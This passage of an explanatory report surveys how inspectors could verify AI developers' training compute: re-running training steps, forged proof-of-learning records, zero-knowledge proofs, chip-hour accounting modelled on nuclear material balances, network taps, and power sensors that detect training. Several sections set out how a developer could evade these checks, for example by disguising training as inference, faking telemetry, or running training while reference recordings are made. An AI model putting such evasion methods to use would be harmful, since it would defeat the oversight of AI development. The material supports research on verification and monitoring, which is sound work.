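Re-running a sample of training steps takes little computing. At 16 million tokens a step, a run like Llama's takes about a million steps. As with chips, checking 300 at random will probably expose a record in which 1% of the steps are false, and this uses only about 0.03% of the original computing. Storage is the larger obstacle. One copy of Llama's weights takes up about 810 gigabytes, so saving a copy after every step would require about 800 petabytes. Saving one every 1,000 steps would cut that to less than a petabyte, but checking an interval would then mean repeating 1,000 steps.

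Random checks work poorly if the record is false in only one place. A large amount of training could be missing at a single point, where the weights jump to values that the declared step couldn't have produced. If one step in a million is false, 300 random checks have a 0.03% chance of finding it. Jia and colleagues therefore had the inspector re-run the intervals in which the weights changed most.

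Inspectors also need to check the weights that training started from, which are normally random. If those weights came from an earlier, undeclared run, the record could be accurate for every later step and still omit most of the compute. In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) describe a way for the developer to commit in advance to the random numbers used to initialize the model, so that inspectors can regenerate the starting weights.

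### Forged records

Jia and colleagues wanted to help developers prove that they owned a model, so they considered a thief who had stolen the weights and needed a false training history for them. A regulator worries about a developer that wants to report a shorter history than the real one. Both forgers have much the same task, which is to fabricate a plausible history for existing weights using little compute. Jia and colleagues argued from experiments that forging a record would take at least as much compute as training the model honestly.

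Zhang and colleagues (2022) soon produced forgeries that took less computation. Fang and colleagues (2023), in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, then found forgeries that took even less and worked against more versions of the check. They concluded that nobody can build a provably secure version of the check without a better theory of how training works.

Repeating a training step rarely gives exactly the same weights, because chips add numbers in varying order and round the results. An inspector therefore has to accept small differences, and a forger can exploit that tolerance.

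Choi and colleagues added a test that doesn't depend on matching weights. For a while after training on a passage, a model predicts it better than it otherwise would. The inspector checks whether each checkpoint shows this effect for the data the developer says it was just trained on. Together with the committed random numbers, their tests caught all the forgeries then known from research on proof-of-learning. But the experiments used much smaller models than today's largest. Small amounts of undeclared data can also escape the test, which matters more when looking for a hidden behaviour than when checking a compute total.

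Requiring exactly repeatable training would remove the tolerance, but it would slow training. Inspectors would also still need access to weights, data and code, which developers are least willing to share.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince another that a calculation was done correctly without revealing its inputs. A developer could use one to prove to an inspector that its training followed a fixed procedure and used less than a given number of FLOP. The inspector would learn nothing else about the model.

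Cryptographic proofs of training have so far been much too slow to use. One of the fastest systems takes up to 15 minutes to prove a single forward pass of a 13-billion-parameter model, while a large training run has about a million steps, each with forward and backward passes over millions of tokens. Baker and colleagues reported an estimated overhead of about 500,000 times relative to training itself. Existing systems also convert the model to exact whole-number arithmetic, so they prove a slightly different calculation from the one the chips did.

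In the June 2026 preprint *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang propose avoiding most of this overhead by proving only a sample of steps. Before training, the developer publishes a combined hash of the model's design, data and starting weights. During training, the chips hash selected intermediate results at every step. A recorder, ideally owned by the inspector, separately hashes the traffic between servers so that the developer can't invent a training run.

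The inspector can then challenge any step. The developer repeats that step on its own chips and feeds the results into a program that generates the proof. This program checks that the results match the published hashes and that a random sample of the arithmetic is correct. It uses the same rounding as the chips, so the developer doesn't need to convert the model. The inspector receives the proof but not the weights.

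Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate the extra cost of training at about 2% to 10% for a model like Llama 3.1 405B:

| Source of cost | Estimated share of training cost |
|---|---|
| **Making every step exactly repeatable** | 1.6% to 8.2% |
| **Hashing intermediate results** | 0.5% to 1.5% |
| **Storing recent weights** | Under 0.1% |

The claim of single-digit overhead is plausible but unproven. The repeatability figures come from a test of a 7-billion-parameter model on eight H100s. Llama 3.1 405B has nearly 60 times as many parameters and was trained on about 2,000 times as many chips. The hashing estimate also assumes better software than is now available. With current software, hashing adds 1.6% to 3.3%, which would raise the total overhead to about 3% to 11.5%.

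Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues describe their overhead as roughly five orders of magnitude below the earlier estimate. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because their percentage covers only the overhead added to training and leaves out generating the proofs. They also check only a sample, so a single false step could again go unnoticed. They cite the PCP theorem, a result in computer science which shows that a verifier can check a long proof by reading a few random parts of it. But the theorem requires the proof to be in a redundant form that spreads any error widely, and an ordinary training record has no such redundancy. Unless the network recordings expose the false step, random sampling will probably miss it.

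The design doesn't yet cover how developers train most leading models. It applies only to the main training run of a dense model in one data centre. This excludes reinforcement learning and mixture-of-experts models such as Kimi K2, which has about a trillion parameters but uses only 32 billion for each token. The recorder also can't capture traffic between chips inside the same server.

These gaps are on a list of 13 open research and engineering problems. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues think the central engineering problem is matching the recorded network traffic to the calculations that produced it. Another difficulty comes from a common way of dividing each layer of a model among chips. Making the communication between those chips exactly repeatable currently reduces the network's bandwidth by 64% to 89%, and the software that might fix this doesn't exist yet.

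They expect a deployable proof of concept within about 36 months, or by mid-2029, compared with six to ten years for purpose-built verification chips. That seems optimistic because so many problems remain unsolved. Developers could adopt some parts earlier, such as hashing checkpoints and making training repeatable, which would already help an inspector who re-runs samples in the ordinary way.

### Why a proven run may not be the only one

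For now, re-running samples of a training run gives the best evidence that a developer has described the run truthfully, provided that the developer committed to its checkpoints during training and inspectors have verified the starting weights. A skilled forger could still fool this check. The two formulas can expose careless or exaggerated claims, and their results are more convincing when the chip-hours come from a cloud company that the developer doesn't control. A zero-knowledge proof might eventually give evidence similar to that from re-running, without exposing the model.

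All of these methods start with a training run that the developer declares. If the developer also trained a second model on other chips, the first run's checkpoints would contain no trace of it, and every step of the first run would still pass verification. Even for the declared model, the record can show which text was used in training, but not how much compute another model used to generate that text.

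Verifying a training run accounts for only some of the developer's available chip-hours. The run in the earlier example used 10,000 chips for 90 days, or 21.6 million chip-hours. A developer with three clusters of 8,000 chips would have had 51.8 million chip-hours available in that time, so inspectors would still have to find out what the chips did during the other 30.2 million.

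## How can all the computing time at a declared site be accounted for?

The developer's other 30.2 million chip-hours may have gone mostly on answering customers' questions, small experiments and repairs. Compute accounting is a way to find out. Inspectors subtract everything the developer can prove from everything the chips could have done:

unexplained chip-hours = available chip-hours − proven work − proven idle time.

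Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, put the burden on the site's operator to show that too few chip-hours remain unverified for a violation. The operator can therefore leave some hours unexplained, but how many depends on the size of the run that inspectors want to rule out.

Cloud companies already keep some of the necessary records, because they bill by the chip-hour. Avellar and Grunewald propose that each cloud company calculate the total FLOP used by each customer's jobs and check it against the chip-hours billed. Customers could spread their work over several cloud companies, so the companies would also need to share information. But a bill shows only who paid for a chip, which may have sat idle or done something other than what the customer declared.

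### The nuclear balance

Nuclear inspectors do a similar calculation for uranium and plutonium, covering one area over one period, as Avenhaus and Jaech, in *On Subdividing Material Balances in Time and/or Space*, explain. They call the remainder "material unaccounted for", or MUF. The formula, from the US Department of Energy's *material unaccounted for* entry, is

MUF = (PB + X − Y) − PE.

PB is the physical inventory at the beginning, X is what came in, Y is what left, and PE is the physical inventory at the end. If a plant starts with 500 kg, receives 2,000 kg, ships 1,900 kg and finds 597 kg at the end, its MUF is 3 kg.

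Whether 3 kg is alarming depends on the kind of plant. If the plant handles countable items, such as sealed fuel assemblies, MUF should be zero, and inspectors investigate anything else. If it handles powders or liquids, inspectors expect some MUF because measurements are imprecise. They combine the uncertainties of the four terms into a standard error, the typical size of a chance discrepancy. A MUF of 3 kg could easily be due to chance if the standard error is 2 kg, but is very unlikely to be if the standard error is 0.5 kg.

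Inspectors can count 100,000 chips exactly, as they count nuclear fuel assemblies, so they know the available chip-hours almost exactly. But they have to estimate how many of those hours the declared work needed, much as they estimate the amount of nuclear material in a powder, and nearly all the uncertainty comes from that estimate.

Compute is harder to account for than nuclear material in one respect, because inspectors can't measure a chip-hour after it has been used. If a nuclear plant's result looks odd, they can weigh the remaining material again, but with compute they have to collect evidence while the chips are running. They also need to know that no chips were added or removed during the period. Nuclear inspections similarly use seals and cameras to complement the measurements (Sandia National Laboratories' *MUF and SigmaMUF*).

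### An invented example

Suppose a site has 100,000 chips and inspectors examine its records for 90 days. All the numbers here are invented.

| Entry | Chip-hours (millions) |
|---|---|
| **Available** | 216 |
| **Training** | 120 |
| **Inference** | 70 |
| **Experiments** | 12 |
| **Idle** | 10 |
| **Unexplained** | 4 |

The operator has explained 212 million chip-hours, or 98% of the total. If each chip does 4 × 10^14 useful FLOP a second, the other 4 million chip-hours could hold

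4 × 10^6 × 3,600 × 4 × 10^14 ≈ 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP.

A hidden training run of 10^25 FLOP would need 6.9 million chip-hours, or 3.2% of capacity, so it seems not to fit.

But suppose the remainder has a standard error of 2% of capacity, or 4.3 million chip-hours. The hidden run would need 6.9 million chip-hours, which is only 1.6 standard errors. The observed remainder of 4 million is 0.9 standard errors above zero and 0.7 below 6.9 million, so it fits a site with the hidden run slightly better than a site without one.

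If inspectors raised an alarm whenever the remainder exceeded 7.1 million chip-hours, an honest site would set it off in about one period in 20, assuming errors follow a bell curve. It would miss a hidden run of 10^25 FLOP about half the time. To catch that run 95% of the time without causing more false alarms, inspectors would need to cut the standard error to about 1%.

This is much harder at larger sites. With a million chips, 2% of capacity is 43 million chip-hours, enough for about 6 × 10^25 FLOP. Six runs of 10^25 FLOP could fit within a single standard error, and inspectors would need an error of about 0.1% to detect one such run reliably.

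Shorter accounting periods make the hidden run easier to detect if it is concentrated in time. If it all happened in one month, it would use 9.6% of that month's capacity, or 4.8 standard errors. If it were spread evenly over the 90 days, it would use 3.2% of each month's capacity, and monthly accounts would help only if their errors were independent. Often they won't be, because inspectors make the same assumptions about efficiency every month.

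### Why the work doesn't fill the hours

Chips often do more operations than the usual training formula counts. A chip produces intermediate results in the forward pass that it needs again in the backward pass. Storing them all takes a lot of memory, so developers often discard some and recompute them. Scher and Thiergart give the example of a developer that declares a run of 10^25 FLOP while its chips perform 1.5 × 10^25. The declaration is honest, because the formula counts each operation once. But an inspector who measured the chips' activity would find 5 × 10^24 FLOP that the declaration doesn't cover. A dishonest developer could blame recomputation for a gap that came from other work.

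The 50% figure seems high for ordinary recomputation. Repeating the whole forward pass once adds two operations per parameter per token to the usual six, an increase of a third. Inspectors could treat a third as the normal maximum and re-run part of the job to measure how much recomputation the code does.

Inference creates larger gaps. A language model can process a whole prompt at once, which keeps the chip's arithmetic units busy, but it writes its answer one token at a time. For each new token, the chip must fetch weights from memory, which leaves its arithmetic units mostly idle. According to Baker and colleagues, utilisation can range from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the work, the hardware and the software.

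Suppose a developer proves that it did 10^24 FLOP of inference on chips with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP a second. This would take 2.8 million chip-hours at 10% utilisation and 5.6 million at 5%. An inspector who doesn't know which utilisation figure is right could be wrong by 2.8 million chip-hours on this entry alone.

### Turning operations into hours

Baker and colleagues describe three ways to compare proven work with a site's total use.

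| Method | What inspectors measure | What they credit to the developer | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Assume efficient work** | Chip-hours in use | The hours that the declared operations would take at the best practical utilisation | Honest developers may be less efficient |
| **Estimate operations from power** | Power draw | The declared operations, plus a capped allowance for recomputation | Energy per operation varies |
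| **Match physical patterns** | Chip-hours in use | Hours whose power or data-traffic pattern fits verified work | A developer may imitate the pattern |

The method that assumes efficient work rearranges the hardware formula for training compute:

credited chip-hours = declared FLOP / (peak FLOP per hour × utilisation).

In the earlier example, a training run used 21.6 million chip-hours at 40% utilisation. Baker and colleagues note that developers commonly reach about 50% in training. If inspectors assumed 50%, they would account for only 17.3 million chip-hours and find 4.3 million unexplained, even though the developer had hidden nothing. If they assumed 40% and the developer secretly reached 50%, it could use the spare 4.3 million chip-hours for undeclared work.

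Baker and colleagues prefer to assume high efficiency, because this leaves a developer less room to hide work. To avoid false alarms, they suggest that inspectors help honest developers reach that level. This would be awkward between rivals, since it means handing over technology.

Estimating operations from power avoids assumptions about how efficiently the developer uses its chips, but inspectors then need to know how much energy each operation takes. That energy varies with the number format, memory use, clock speed and temperature. When Meta trained Llama 3, training speed varied by 1–2% with the time of day. The hidden run in the invented example was only 3.2% of capacity, so even small variations matter.

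None of these calculations shows that the declared work took place. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) points out that a power meter can't confirm it either. Inspectors therefore have to re-run a sample of the work. They should choose chip-hours at random instead of jobs, so that large jobs get more checks. If 300 checks all passed, up to about 2 million chip-hours in the invented example could still be falsely declared, at the 95% confidence used for sampling chips. With 3,000 checks, the limit would fall to about 200,000.

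### Idle chips and other work

Idle time is easy to prove if the chips have no power. Baker and colleagues suggest putting a meter on each server's power supply, though inspectors would also have to look for hidden cables and unmetered generators. A chip that is switched on but idle is harder to check, because it still draws some power. Sensors may be able to distinguish idling from training, but *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) warns that an operator can spoof the recording that the system uses to learn what permitted work looks like.

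Some sites also use AI chips for weather models, simulations or cryptocurrency mining. Inspectors can check mining quickly from its output, but they may need to examine the code for other work or re-run it using a method suited to it. Operators could also move such work to ordinary processors. Baker and colleagues suggest checking that the declared use makes sense for the company. For example, inspectors should question an AI developer that claims to have spent $1 billion on computing for weather models.

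Operators can also show that some chips couldn't have taken part in a large training run. Large training runs need fast connections among thousands of chips, while inference can run on a few dozen. Scher and Thiergart propose dividing chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and connections to the outside that have only enough capacity for text. Inspectors could check the cables without seeing any code.

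If half the chips in the invented example were in such groups, inspectors would have only 108 million chip-hours left to explain. At the same percentage error, a hidden run of 10^25 FLOP on the other chips would be 3.2 standard errors instead of 1.6. Using such groups is probably the cheapest way to improve the accounts, but it may stop working if developers learn to train well over slow connections. The limits could also prevent the chips from serving images or video.

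### Six layers of evidence

Baker and colleagues would combine several kinds of evidence. They propose six layers: security features inside chips, network taps, physical sensors, whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. Each should eventually be able to verify compliance by itself. For compute accounting, the layer that uses sensors would work as follows:

1. The developer declares its jobs and keeps the code and data needed to repeat them.
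2. Meters record how many chip-hours the site uses.
3. Inspectors re-run random parts of the jobs on a "trusted cluster". They supply and operate its computers, while the developer controls what information leaves.
4. They convert the verified work into chip-hours and compare it with the meter readings.

Network taps, which copy the data passing between machines, could provide a separate check. Employees could provide another by reporting hidden work. Meta named 529 contributors to Llama 3, and a large hidden project would need some people in similar roles to keep quiet. Baker and colleagues propose that relevant employees regularly visit an office the inspectors control, so that a whistleblower wouldn't stand out.

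The layers require different kinds of trust. Inspectors can use the security features only if they trust the chip's maker. Both sides have to examine the taps and sensors, because inspectors fear tampering and the developer fears spying. Interviews and whistleblower programmes work only if the developer can't ensure the loyalty of everyone involved.

Those programmes could start soonest, though nobody knows how reliable they would be. Baker and colleagues expect that developers could get around the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. Precise measurements might also require a sensor or tap for every chip, which would mean making and installing millions of devices. Using one per rack would be cheaper but less accurate. Replacing chips with weak security would cost far more. At $30,000 each, 4 million H100s would cost $120 billion.

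### Network taps and a sealed room

Rival governments may be unable to agree on any computer that both trust. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 working paper from MIRI, proposes a system that doesn't need one:

1. Taps hash all the traffic that enters or leaves a group of servers, and both sides receive the hashes.
2. The developer keeps the original traffic and lists which hashes belong to which job.
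3. Inspectors later choose some hashes at random. The developer sends the matching data to a sealed room inside its own data centre.
4. Three sets of computers check the data against the hashes and repeat the work. The developer trusts one set, the inspectors trust another, and a third party trusts the last.
5. If all three agree, a short result leaves the room. If they disagree, nothing leaves and the two sides investigate.

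Each side needs to trust only its own computers and simple parts that both sides can inspect, such as glass splitters that copy a light signal without electronics. Guards and cameras also have to protect the equipment. Inspectors can repeat the work on fast chips they don't trust, as long as they keep the developer's claimed result off those chips.

To repeat inference exactly, the developer has to record the hardware type, the software, the weights, how it divided the model among chips, and how many requests it processed together. Cankaya notes that only the last of these changes from moment to moment, so the extra records should be small. Training is harder to monitor because the chips exchange far more data. The taps would have to surround a whole training cluster or handle the much faster connections inside it.

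The design can't yet produce a full account of the chip-hours. Taps record traffic in and out, but that alone doesn't show how busy the chips were in between. Cankaya leaves the section on resource accounting largely empty until other researchers publish their work. Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that compute accounting would take less than a year to develop, which now looks optimistic.

For now, the system relies on making the results of hidden work hard to extract. Cankaya thinks engineers could limit secret communication from the servers to less than a few kilobits a second. At one kilobit a second, copying a terabyte of weights would take about 250 years. But about 20 words of text could still get out every second, so this limit protects better against hidden training than against hidden inference. Inspectors could also erase leftover data by filling a machine's memory with random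 numbers and checking that they are all there. This would take tens of minutes for working memory and hours for built-in drives.

Cankaya wants a system that governments could install within weeks or months, at less than 10% of the cost of the chips and ideally below 1%. For 100,000 chips at $30,000 each, 1% would be $30 million. These are goals for a design that still needs a prototype, so they are weak evidence of what it will cost.

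Zero-knowledge proofs might eventually replace the sealed room. Cankaya calculates that a company with 200,000 chips could add 100 more to generate proofs, enough to check about 11,000 requests a day. If all passed, inspectors could be 95% confident that less than 0.028% of that day's requests broke the rules. The calculation assumes a model with 13 billion parameters, and proofs for larger models would take more computation. The proofs would also cover only recorded requests, so they wouldn't reveal work that the developer left out of the records.

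### A shared data centre

Another scheme would move the testing to a data centre that both sides have examined. Harack, Trager and colleagues propose this in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a study led by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. Governments would install narrow-purpose verification devices in data centres and build the shared facility, possibly on neutral ground. The facility would run tests on confidential material and release only the results.

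They designed it for difficult conditions. For instance, they assume that armed forces will use AI for secret work that a treaty might cover, and that developers can divide training among small data centres with little loss. Inspectors would therefore have to install devices at small sites too, which would raise the cost.

Both sides would have to trust the shared data centre and the devices that supply its evidence. One building is easier to guard than a sealed room at every site, but confidential data would presumably have to be sent there. Governments might accept this for commercial models but not for military ones.

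Harack and colleagues conclude that inspectors can't verify compliance with rules on data-centre computing today, but could after five years of serious effort. They expect some agreements to need major investments in verification equipment.

### A second processor beside each chip

The most direct way to account for computing would be to record it at the chip. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes putting each AI chip, or several together, in a tamper-proof case with a "guarantee processor". All data entering or leaving the chip would pass through this processor, which would record the work, sign the record and combine it with records from other cases. Inspectors might then receive a statement that a model took less than a given number of FLOP, without seeing the exact total or the model.

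If someone tried to open the case, the device would erase its secret keys and could permanently disable the chip. Because each case protects its own records, the method could also work when inspectors don't know where the chips are. The other designs depend more heavily on watching the building.

Both sides would have to trust the processor, the case and the factories that made them. Petrie and colleagues propose publishing the whole design and letting governments monitor the supply chain. The processor could also enforce rules, for example by stopping a chip that lacks a valid licence. A government may reasonably fear that a rival could use that power against it, so the design lets the parties choose who sets the rules. The processor can also report without enforcing any rules.

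Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that the technology would take two to five years, although one version that fits existing chips might take less than two years. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible, but expect early ones to be less secure. If each case holds eight chips, a site with 100,000 chips would need 12,500 cases, and the 20.2 million chips that Epoch AI counted would need about 2.5 million cases.

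| Design | How it proves work | Whom or what each side must trust | Readiness | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Six layers** (Baker and colleagues) | Meters and re-running samples, with staff and intelligence as separate checks | Depends on the layer | Staff programmes soon; technical layers need research | Up to one device per chip |
| **Taps and sealed room** (Cankaya) | Hashed traffic and re-running samples | Its own computers, simple optical parts and guards | Draft design; aims for installation in weeks or months | Target below 10% of hardware, ideally 1% |
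| **Shared data centre** (Harack and colleagues) | Devices at each site and confidential tests at a shared one | The devices and the shared site | About five years of serious effort | Major investment |
| **Guarantee processors** (Petrie and colleagues) | Signed records made beside each chip | The open design, the case and the supply chain | Two to five years, by a 2024 estimate | A case for each chip or server |

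Guarantee processors could give the most precise accounts, because inspectors wouldn't have to infer operations from power or time. But a flaw in their design could affect every site at once. A government that needed inspections sooner would do better to start with meters, sample re-runs and limits on connections, though these could rule out only fairly large hidden runs.

### What to do with unexplained hours

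The 4 million unexplained chip-hours in the invented example wouldn't be enough to accuse the operator of anything. Baker and colleagues propose that inspectors first ask the operator for an explanation. Repair logs or records of failed jobs might account for some of the time. If not, inspectors could re-run more of the work, starting with the entries that have the largest errors, and then ask for more access to staff and code. In an extreme case they could demand that the operator switch off some clusters during the investigation, which would be very expensive if the suspicion were wrong.

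Inspectors should also keep the results from earlier periods. At an honest site with unbiased measurements, the remainder should be negative about as often as positive. If the site had 4 million unexplained chip-hours in each of eight consecutive quarters, the combined result would be 2.6 standard errors above zero, assuming independent errors. That would be unlikely by chance, but it could happen if the assumed utilisation was slightly too high, so inspectors would need to measure utilisation again before treating the pattern as evidence of a hidden run.

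## Can sensors tell training from other work?

An operator could make its chip-hours balance by recording a training run as inference. In the invented example of compute accounting, a hidden run of 10^25 FLOP needed 6.9 million chip-hours, about a tenth of the 70 million that the operator listed as inference. If the run took place during those hours, the unexplained remainder would not grow. Inspectors could catch this by re-running samples of the declared inference, but they would need the weights and the customers' requests. A sensor that recognised training by its physical effects would need neither, and it could run all the time.

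Researchers published four tests of this idea between June and November 2026. All four detectors recognise ordinary training well, and most disguised training too. But the largest real test used eight chips, and nobody has yet tried any of the detectors in a working data centre.

### Why training leaves a different trace

During inference, a chip draws more power when processing a prompt than when generating the answer. *From Servers to Sites* (2026), a study meant for planning power supplies, describes chips switching rapidly between these two states and idling. Because requests arrive irregularly, the power draw of many chips serving customers usually doesn't rise and fall together.

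Training repeats a step made up of a forward pass, a backward pass and an optimiser update, in which the chip changes the weights. Because of the backward pass, training uses roughly three times as much energy as inference on the same number of tokens. An inspector who sees only the power can't use that ratio directly, because she doesn't know how many tokens the chip processed. The update is easier to spot because it mostly moves numbers in and out of memory, so the chip's power dips briefly each time. Memory use gives another clue, such as how quickly it rises before levelling off.

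### Readings from inside the chip

Nvidia's chips already report their own power draw, temperature, memory use and clock speeds. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) took nine such readings once a second during 1,404 runs on nine types of GPU, from a laptop chip to the B200 used in data centres. Of these runs, 867 were training, 352 were inference and 185 were other work, such as cryptocurrency mining and video rendering. They trained a random forest, a program that combines the votes of several hundred decision trees, to recognise training from 30 seconds of readings.

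It was right 98.2% of the time. It missed 1.1% of the training and wrongly flagged 3.06% of everything else.

The training runs included 421 in disguise. Over five rounds, Rahman and Tajdari invented disguises and then trained the detector to recognise them, ending up with 20 families of disguise. A detector trained only on ordinary work caught anywhere from none to all of the disguised training, depending on the family. Once it was trained on examples of a family, it caught all the training disguised that way. Inspectors can't count on having examples, so the detector's results on unfamiliar families are more useful. It caught 92.2% on average when tested on a family it hadn't been trained on.

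The detector's worst result was catching 43% of a family whose designer could study the inner workings of an earlier version. It caught 87% of a second family designed with the same knowledge. Rahman and Tajdari call such access a disaster scenario, comparable to a developer infiltrating the regulator and stealing its software. Between rival states, such access seems closer to the normal case, because a government that lets foreign inspectors install monitoring software will probably insist on examining it first.

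These percentages also assume that the readings are real. The operator's own software collects them, so the operator could fake the readings or replay old ones. Rahman and Tajdari therefore ask for three protections: a way of reading the chip that the operator can't tamper with, signatures from a hardware key that also rule out replays, and proof that nobody has altered the monitoring program. According to *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, the tamper-resistant reading path and the monitoring firmware don't exist yet. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence, which reportedly has newer chips sign their readings, may be a start.

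In *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, Saleh K. (2026) looks for signals that might still be useful even if inspectors can trust neither the chip nor the computer around it. The method measures how the timing of calculations and memory access changes when a chip is busy. This can reveal patterns of use, but the measurements still run on the operator's hardware.

### A probe on the power cable

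Inspectors can avoid relying on the operator's software by measuring the hardware from outside. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cable of a single H200, a successor to the H100. They made 930 five-second recordings of ordinary work, covering 17 language models with 4 to 21 billion parameters and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their detector told training, inference and other work apart with 97% accuracy on models that were absent from its training data.

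The probe took 10 million samples a second, but accuracy was still 94.6% with 1/256 as many. Sampling more slowly could make the sensors cheaper and help protect developers' secrets, since other researchers have recovered the design and even the weights of neural networks from physical signals like these. Inspectors could agree to sample slowly and keep only a few summary statistics (the detector uses 30), although a developer would want to test for itself how much those statistics reveal.

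Another 680 recordings contained disguised training. The four disguises reduced training speed by 28% to 69% in the models listed. The detector was trained on three disguises and tested on the fourth, with each disguise held out in turn. It detected at least 99% of the training for three of the disguises, but only 48% to 88% for the other. Adding a rule that checks for the dip during the optimiser update raised this to at least 98%. Gargiulo and Kulp designed that rule for this disguise, so it's unclear how much it would help against a new one.

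The 97% figure is probably also slightly too high, because the inference recordings cover only prompt processing. They leave out the writing of answers, which is a large part of what a chatbot's chips do.

A probe that the inspectors own measures the power the chip actually draws, but they need access to the machine and have to guard the probe afterwards. They can also use it alongside the chip's built-in readings. Rahman and Tajdari connected one desktop computer to a smart plug and compared the power at the wall with what the chip reported. The rest of the computer drew about 68 to 80 watts with ordinary work and 180 to 230 watts with some of the disguises. The chip's own readings didn't show this increase.

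### Looking for training, or for anything undeclared

Both of these detectors learned from labelled examples of training. Scher and Thiergart had described an alternative, in which inspectors record what the declared work looks like and treat anything else as suspicious. The inspectors then don't have to predict how an operator might disguise training. Training should also be harder to hide, because it has to resemble the declared work instead of just looking unlike training.

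Tom Kimpson of the University of Melbourne tested this approach in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*. He recorded 23.4 hours of current from one H200 GPU and fitted a detector only to the declared work, which was processing prompts, writing answers and idling. The detector flagged at least 99.9% of five-second windows containing training, including training under five kinds of disguise. He also ran it continuously, with an alarm that went off when it flagged three of five consecutive windows. This caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among the declared inference, some only five seconds long, after a median delay of three seconds.

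The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours, but the chip was idle for 8.35 of those hours and served requests for only about 28 minutes. There were no false alarms in those 28 minutes, but that is too short to rule out a rate as high as six an hour. The model had only 168 million parameters, and Kimpson didn't try the disguise that had worked best in the two earlier studies or adapt any disguise to his detector.

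He tried Gargiulo and Kulp's approach on his own recordings, using two detectors fitted to their data. One caught all three runs of a type of hidden training but also flagged every window of legitimate prompt processing. The other flagged only 2.4% of those windows but missed one of the three runs entirely. An inspector who brings a ready-made detector to a new site may not know whether it will flag legitimate work or miss hidden training there.

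The alternative also has a drawback, because an alarm means only that the chip did something undeclared. The monitor was in alarm 99.8% of the time during undeclared non-AI work. Operators would have to declare every kind of work, and inspectors would have to record it all. That seems manageable at a site that serves a few models, but much less so at a cloud company whose customers run whatever they like. There, a detector that has learned to recognize training is probably the better choice, despite its weakness against new disguises.

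### When the reference recording is wrong

The detector learns what is normal from some recordings of declared work, and others are used to set how unusual a window must be before the detector flags it. A mistake in the recordings can have opposite effects, depending on which of these two groups it is in.

When Kimpson left idling out of both sets, the monitor's alarm was on for 99.97% of the time the chip was idle. Inspectors would notice such a failure within minutes. When idling was missing only from the first set, the detector still registered it as unusual, but including it in the second set stopped the monitor from raising alarms for anything that unusual. The monitor then missed all 188 episodes and raised no alarms on declared work, so to inspectors it would look the same as a monitor at an honest site.

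This can happen without cheating, but an operator might also deliberately run training while inspectors make the recordings. In Kimpson's tests, training in either set could prevent the monitor from detecting later training, again without any alarms.

If a monitor raises no alarms, inspectors can test it by running some training that they know about. The monitor that had missed all the episodes flagged only 0.17% of ordinary training, so a single trial would have revealed the problem. But in another case the monitor flagged more than 99% of ordinary training and still missed a hidden run that looked more like the declared work. Inspectors therefore need trials that resemble the declared work as closely as a hidden run might, and they need to watch the reference recordings being made. They should also spread those recordings over several days, because a monitor using a short reference recording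 from one day flagged 29% of the same declared work on other days.

### From one chip to a whole site

Putting a probe on each of 100,000 chips would take a lot of work, so inspectors might prefer to measure whole racks or buildings. In one respect, large training runs are easier to detect at that level, because all the chips take each step together and then exchange results, so their power use rises and falls together. *EasyRider* (2026), a study of power smoothing, notes that a large cluster's power draw may drop by 80% to 95% in a fraction of a second, every few seconds. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) puts the swing at 66.7 megawatts for an illustrative cluster of 100,000 H100s.

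Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, built a detector that looks for this rhythm. Real training slows down and speeds up, so they borrowed a method from sonar and gravitational-wave research that can follow a drifting signal. It divides five minutes of readings into 36 overlapping frames and measures the strength of each frequency in every frame. Then it finds the path through the frames with the highest score:

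V = (sum of L − sum of J) / 36.

L is the natural logarithm of the signal's strength at the chosen frequency, relative to the median in that frame. J is the size of the jump from the previous frame's frequency, in steps of 0.0625 hertz. A steady or slowly drifting rhythm gives a high score. Inference can have strong frequencies too, but they jump between frames, and the penalty for jumps lowers the score. In one example, inference scored 0.73, below the alarm threshold of about 0.91.

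The detector found at least 96% of undisguised training with a false-alarm rate of 1%. A fairly simple meter is enough, as long as it takes two readings a second and averages each over no more than half a second. Only one of eight disguises worked well, and only in extreme form, when it hid training in up to 73% of five-minute windows. Over a full day, the detector still caught at least 87% of such runs. In small experiments, training with this disguise needed 93% to 267% more compute to reach the same result.

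Kimpson and colleagues simulated all the power traces because real ones from data centres are proprietary. They based the training part on published measurements but had to design much of the inference part themselves. Their main training run also accounted for 90% of the AI load. The hidden run in the accounting example used only 3.2% of the site's capacity, and a single meter for the whole site might well miss it. Meters on groups of racks would be more likely to detect it.

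Batteries that smooth the load for the electricity grid could remove the rhythm before it reaches a meter outside. A second meter between the batteries and the chips would still detect it.

| Study | What it measures | Tested on | Main result | Hardest disguise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | Nine built-in readings | Nine GPU types, up to eight chips at once | 98.2% accuracy | 43% caught |
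| Gargiulo and Kulp | Current to one chip | One H200 | 97% accuracy on new models | 48–88% caught; at least 98% with an added rule |
| Kimpson | Current to one chip | One H200 | At least 99.9% of training windows flagged | None adapted to the detector |
| Kimpson and colleagues | Power of a whole site | Simulated traces | At least 96% of undisguised training found | 87% of runs caught within a day |

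### Innocent work with the same rhythm

Kimpson and colleagues also simulated five loads that weren't training but had a similar cycle:

- a program that goes through all the motions of training and then discards the changes to the weights;
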